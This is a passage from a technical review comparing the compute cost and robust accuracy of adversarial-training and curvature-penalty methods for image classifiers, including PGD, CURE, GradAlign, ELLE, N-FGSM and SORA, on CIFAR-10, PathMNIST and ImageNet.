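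Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write that computing the penalty takes two backward passes, compared with around ten for a strong attack, which suggests a fivefold reduction in computation. They count only the backward passes in steps 1 and 2, leaving out differentiation of the penalty, which takes the most computation. Their figure for the attack also leaves out the weight update, but that adds only two passes in adversarial training. When all forward and backward passes are included, CURE takes about ten, compared with 22 for PGD-10 and 16 for PGD-7.

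The local linearity regulariser (LLR) of Qin and colleagues searches for the worst departure from linearity. With K search steps, it takes about 2K + 7 passes by the same rule.

| Training | Passes per batch | Multiple of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 1 |
| SAM on clean images | 4 | 2 |
| One-step adversarial | 4 | 2 |
| Gradient penalty | 5 | 2.5 |
| PGD-3 adversarial | 8 | 4 |
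| CURE | about 10 | 5 |
| LLR, 2 search steps (ImageNet) | about 11 | 5.5 |
| PGD-7 adversarial | 16 | 8 |
| PGD-10 adversarial | 22 | 11 |
| PGD-10 adversarial with SAM or AWP | 24 | 12 |
| LLR, 15 search steps (CIFAR-10) | about 37 | 18.5 |

The adversarial baseline for LLR on ImageNet needed 62 passes, so LLR was much cheaper there. On CIFAR-10, it cost more than PGD-10 training.

### Measured times

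Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues timed three kinds of training for the Swin-B transformer on the same eight V100 GPUs, averaging three runs of each:

| Training | Passes | Seconds per batch | Time relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.749 | 1 |
| Gradient penalty | 5 | 1.848 | 2.47 |
| PGD-3 adversarial | 8 | 2.943 | 3.93 |

The pass counts predict ratios of 2.5 and 4, so they are an excellent guide here.

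Pass counts predict training time less well for the finite-difference version of the penalty. It needs about five passes: two for the loss and input gradient, one for the second loss and two for the weight update. Yet Finlay and Oberman report only 50% more training time than ordinary training on ImageNet. The difference may be due to other work, such as loading images, which takes the same time however many passes there are. Their run took 33 hours on four consumer GPUs. They say two earlier groups needed dozens or hundreds of GPUs for over a week to train adversarially on ImageNet.

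SAM doubles the computation needed to train on clean images but adds little to adversarial training with a multi-step attack. Training with PGD-10 already takes 22 passes, 20 of them for the attack, and SAM adds two more, or 9%. Yan and colleagues measured a similar difference when they trained a WideResNet-34-10 with ten-step ℓ2 attacks. SAM took 67,741 seconds, about two hours (12%) longer than Muon's 60,415. The measured gap may be larger than 9% because SAM's extra backward pass also computes weight gradients, while an attack step needs gradients only for the image. With a one-step attack, SAM would raise the number of passes from four to six, an increase of 50%.

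Muon adds almost no training time, since it only reshapes each update after the backward pass. On the larger WideResNet-34-20, 100 epochs of ℓ∞ training took 51 hours 47 minutes with SGD, 51 hours 52 minutes with AdamW and 52 hours 29 minutes with Muon.

Pass counts can be used to compare training time only when the network is the same. With Muon and ℓ2 attacks, the WideResNet-34-20 took about three times as long to train as the WideResNet-34-10, which is half as wide, although both needed the same number of passes.

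### Cheaper attacks

Supporters of adversarial training responded to its cost by making the attack cheaper. Shafahi and colleagues proposed free training in 2019. A backward pass can produce the weight gradient and the input gradient together, but standard adversarial training throws one of them away each time. Free training uses both:

1. Run the network forward and backward on the perturbed batch.
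2. Update the weights with the weight gradient, and the perturbation with the input gradient.
3. Repeat on the same batch, m times in all.
4. Move to the next batch, starting from the perturbation left over from the previous one.

Each repeat in free training takes two passes, the same as a step of ordinary training, and the total stays low because training runs for fewer epochs. The drawback is that each attack step uses a gradient from before the latest weight update. Teymourian and colleagues ran free training with eight repeats for ten epochs, or 160 passes per training image. Thirty epochs of PGD-10 training would take 660 passes.

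FGSM training, which uses a one-step attack, takes only four passes per batch, but Mądry and colleagues found that it gave no robustness to PGD. In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter added a random start. For a radius of 8/255, their method first changes each pixel value by a random amount of up to 8/255 in either direction. It then moves the value 10/255 in the direction of the gradient's sign and clips the total change to 8/255. Thirty epochs take 120 passes per image, fewer than free training.

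### Catastrophic overfitting

Random starts make one-step training work in some settings, but catastrophic overfitting can still occur without warning. Accuracy under PGD then falls to almost zero, often within a single epoch, while accuracy under FGSM rises and may exceed clean accuracy.

Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed CIFAR-10 network, trained with FGSM at 8/255, against FGSM steps of different sizes. Its accuracy was 38% at 3/255, 91% at 5/255 and 58% at 9/255, but below 0.2% under PGD at all three radii. The rise in accuracy between 3/255 and 5/255 shows that the loss did not increase steadily in the direction of the attack. Training had lowered the loss around the points its own attacks reached but left a peak closer to the image, which multi-step attacks find.

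A random start helps partly because it varies the size of the perturbation. With the settings above, about 62% of pixel values end at the full 8/255 and the rest fall between 2/255 and 8/255, for an average of 6.9/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attributed the method's success to this smaller average. Teymourian and colleagues considered the variation more important, because a later method, N-FGSM (2022), uses larger perturbations and still avoids collapse in many settings. N-FGSM doubles the random noise and does not clip the total change to the radius.

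The random start alone is unreliable. In the same researchers' CIFAR-10 tests, it gave 42.5% robust accuracy on a PreActResNet-18, but an average of only 14.2% on the very similar ResNet-18, with a standard deviation of 20 points. We would expect these figures if one ResNet-18 run in three stayed robust and the other two fell to zero robust accuracy.

### Curvature penalties as repairs

The loss has to bend sharply for this collapse to happen, so researchers brought curvature penalties into one-step training to prevent it.

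GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced in 2020, compares the input gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a random point in the allowed set. It adds

$$\lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\Big)$$

to the training loss, where η is the random shift and λ is usually 0.2. If the two gradients are (3, 4) and (4, 3), their cosine is 0.96 and the penalty is 0.008. If they are perpendicular, the penalty is 0.2. Halving both gradients leaves these values unchanged, so GradAlign, unlike CURE, controls only the change in direction.

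Efficient Local Linearity Enforcement (ELLE), which Rocamora and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids differentiating a gradient. It picks two random points a and b in the allowed set and a random point c on the line between them. If the loss were linear, its value at c would be the matching weighted average of its values at a and b. ELLE penalises the squared difference between the actual loss at c and this average. Suppose the loss is 1.00 at a, 1.20 at b and 1.13 halfway between them. The average is 1.10, so the squared difference is 0.0009. Multiplied by the usual weight of 1,000, this gives a penalty of 0.9, almost as large as the loss itself. LLR penalises a similar quantity but searches for the worst point instead of sampling at random.

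SORA (2026) adds no penalty. It uses curvature to decide how far the one-step attack should go. Let g be the input gradient before the step, p its signs and g′ the input gradient after a step of size α. The ratio

$$r=\frac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

compares the slope of the loss in the attack's direction after the step with the slope before it. If the loss is quadratic, it peaks at a step of α/(1 − r). When the slope falls to 60% of its starting value, the peak is 2.5 times as far away as the step just taken. When r is −0.5, the step has gone too far, and the peak lies at two thirds of its length. If r is 1 or more, the loss has no peak in that direction and SORA uses the largest step it allows.

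SORA needs no extra passes because the gradient g′ comes from the backward pass that updates the weights, extended by one layer to reach the image. It keeps a running average of r and applies the result to the next batch, assuming that curvature changes little between batches. In practice, it replaces α in the formula with a constant of 0.02 and caps the step at twice the radius. At a radius of 8/255, the cap applies whenever the average r is above about 0.68. Each pixel value then takes a random step between zero and the chosen size.

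Teymourian and colleagues trained all the networks below themselves, with fixed settings for each method. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at 8/255. PathMNIST is a collection of medical images. The pass counts for GradAlign and ELLE follow the rule used above for CURE.

| Training | Passes per batch | CIFAR-10 clean, PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 robust, PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 robust, WideResNet-28 | PathMNIST robust, PreActResNet-18 |
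|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4 | 83.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| FGSM, random start | 4 | 82.6% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Free training | 16, for fewer epochs | 77.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 31.6% |
| GradAlign | about 12 | 82.4% | 42.5% | 43.6% | 0.8% |
| ELLE | about 10 | 83.7% | 40.6% | 16.9% | 34.6% |
| N-FGSM | 4 | 79.1% | 44.0% | 45.3% | 1.9% |
| SORA | 4 | 79.9% | 43.8% | 45.0% | 35.5% |
| PGD-2 | 6 | 83.8% | 42.3% | 42.7% | 40.8% |
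| PGD-10 | 22 | 79.4% | 46.2% | 47.2% | 50.7% |

Teymourian and colleagues list five passes each for GradAlign and ELLE, but their count excludes the computation graphs. For GradAlign, the count therefore omits the computation needed to differentiate two gradients. ELLE sends three extra images through the network for every training image and backpropagates through all of them. In their timings, ELLE took about twice as long as SORA.

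GradAlign prevented the collapse on the WideResNet but not on PathMNIST. ELLE prevented it on PathMNIST but failed on the WideResNet, apparently because its penalty could grow large enough on such networks to cause numerical overflow. SORA prevented the collapse in both tests and used about as much compute as ordinary one-step training.

On CIFAR-10, however, SORA was no more robust than N-FGSM, which does not measure curvature. SORA used its largest permitted step for almost all of training on that dataset, so its adaptive mechanism had little effect. On PathMNIST, by contrast, removing the mechanism lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.6% to 17.2%. On a WideResNet trained on Tiny ImageNet, SORA reached 14.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 16.6% for N-FGSM, so the claim that it matches or beats the best one-step methods everywhere is too strong.

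A trainer can also use the two gradients that SORA compares to predict a collapse. In one FGSM run, the cosine between them began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD. A trainer could save the computation of regular PGD tests by using this fall as the signal to switch temporarily to a multi-step attack.

### Costs that pass counts leave out

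**Memory.** PGD can discard the record of each attack step before starting the next, so it needs about as much memory as ordinary training. Double backpropagation must keep the record of both passes until the update is complete, although Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained Swin-B this way. GradAlign and ELLE need roughly three times the memory of plain one-step training. If that forces a smaller batch, training may slow further, even with the same number of passes per image.

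**Tuning.** Five runs of a four-pass method take 20 passes per image in each epoch, nearly as many as one run of PGD-10, so a one-step method loses its advantage if it needs several runs to find good settings. Good settings also differ between datasets. Halving N-FGSM's step raised its accuracy under PGD-10 from 18.8% to 37.1% on PathMNIST but lowered it from 48.7% to 39.8% on CIFAR-10. ELLE did best under PGD-10 with a weight of 1,000 on CIFAR-10 and 16,000 on PathMNIST. None of the five weights tried for GradAlign on PathMNIST gave more than 8.7%.

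The comparison on PathMNIST somewhat favours SORA, because its developers had examined how its settings affected results on that dataset, while the rival methods in the main comparison used settings recommended for other datasets. SORA still has the advantage of using the same settings everywhere.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started from a pretrained Swin-B, which let them train for 100 epochs instead of 300 and cut a run from about three weeks to one. Anyone without a suitable pretrained network would also have to do the pretraining. If that took 300 ordinary epochs, it would add 600 passes per image to each method, for a total of 1,100 with the gradient penalty and 1,400 with PGD-3 adversarial training. The gradient penalty would then need 79% as many passes as adversarial training, rather than 63%.

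CURE's run is short, at 20 epochs, because it starts from a pretrained network rather than because of its penalty. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also count the shorter run as an advantage over adversarial training, which usually starts from scratch. But adversarial training can start from a pretrained network too, as it did in their own fine-tuning experiment.

**Number of epochs.** Early stopping, the usual remedy for robust overfitting, also saves computation. To find the peak in robust accuracy, 1,000 held-out images can be tested with PGD-10 after every epoch, which adds about 2% to the computation for PGD-10 training on the other 49,000.

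### Cost per point of robust accuracy

The Swin-B experiment allows the cleanest comparison because the gradient penalty and PGD-3 were both trained for 100 epochs on the same hardware. The gradient penalty adds 1.10 seconds per batch to ordinary training and gives 51.58% robust accuracy, or about 0.02 seconds per percentage point. PGD-3 adds another 1.10 seconds per batch but only 4.54 more points, or about 0.24 seconds per point. Each of these extra points therefore takes about 11 times as much added time as the average point from the penalty.

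But PGD-3 still takes less extra compute per point gained than longer training with the penalty. Thirty extra epochs with a heavier penalty gained 0.9 points, so each point took about 33% of the original run's compute. Using PGD-3 for the original 100 epochs takes 59% more compute than using the penalty, or 13% per point gained.

On CIFAR-10, one-step adversarial training has largely removed the penalties' compute advantage. SORA, a one-step method, reached 44.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on a ResNet-18 with four passes per batch. CURE reached 33.7% on the same architecture with about ten passes, and the gradient penalty reached 39.6% on a close variant with five. SORA's clean accuracy was about two points above the gradient penalty's and 1.5 below CURE's. These results come from different studies with different training recipes, but the gaps in robust accuracy are large. The case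 for the gradient penalty is stronger on full ImageNet, where one-step training with random starts collapsed on Swin-B. The largest images in SORA's tests came from a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

SAM on clean images takes four passes, the same as SORA. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, SORA reached 21.6% robust accuracy, while the SAM network of Wei and colleagues can have at most 6.5%. However, SAM's clean accuracy was 24 points higher, so its extra passes mainly improve clean accuracy.

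The value of extra attack steps depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, going from SORA to PGD-10 adds 18 passes and gains 2.3 points, or about eight passes per point. On PathMNIST, going from SORA to PGD-2 adds two passes and gains 5.3 points, and continuing to PGD-10 gains another 9.9 points at 1.6 passes per point.
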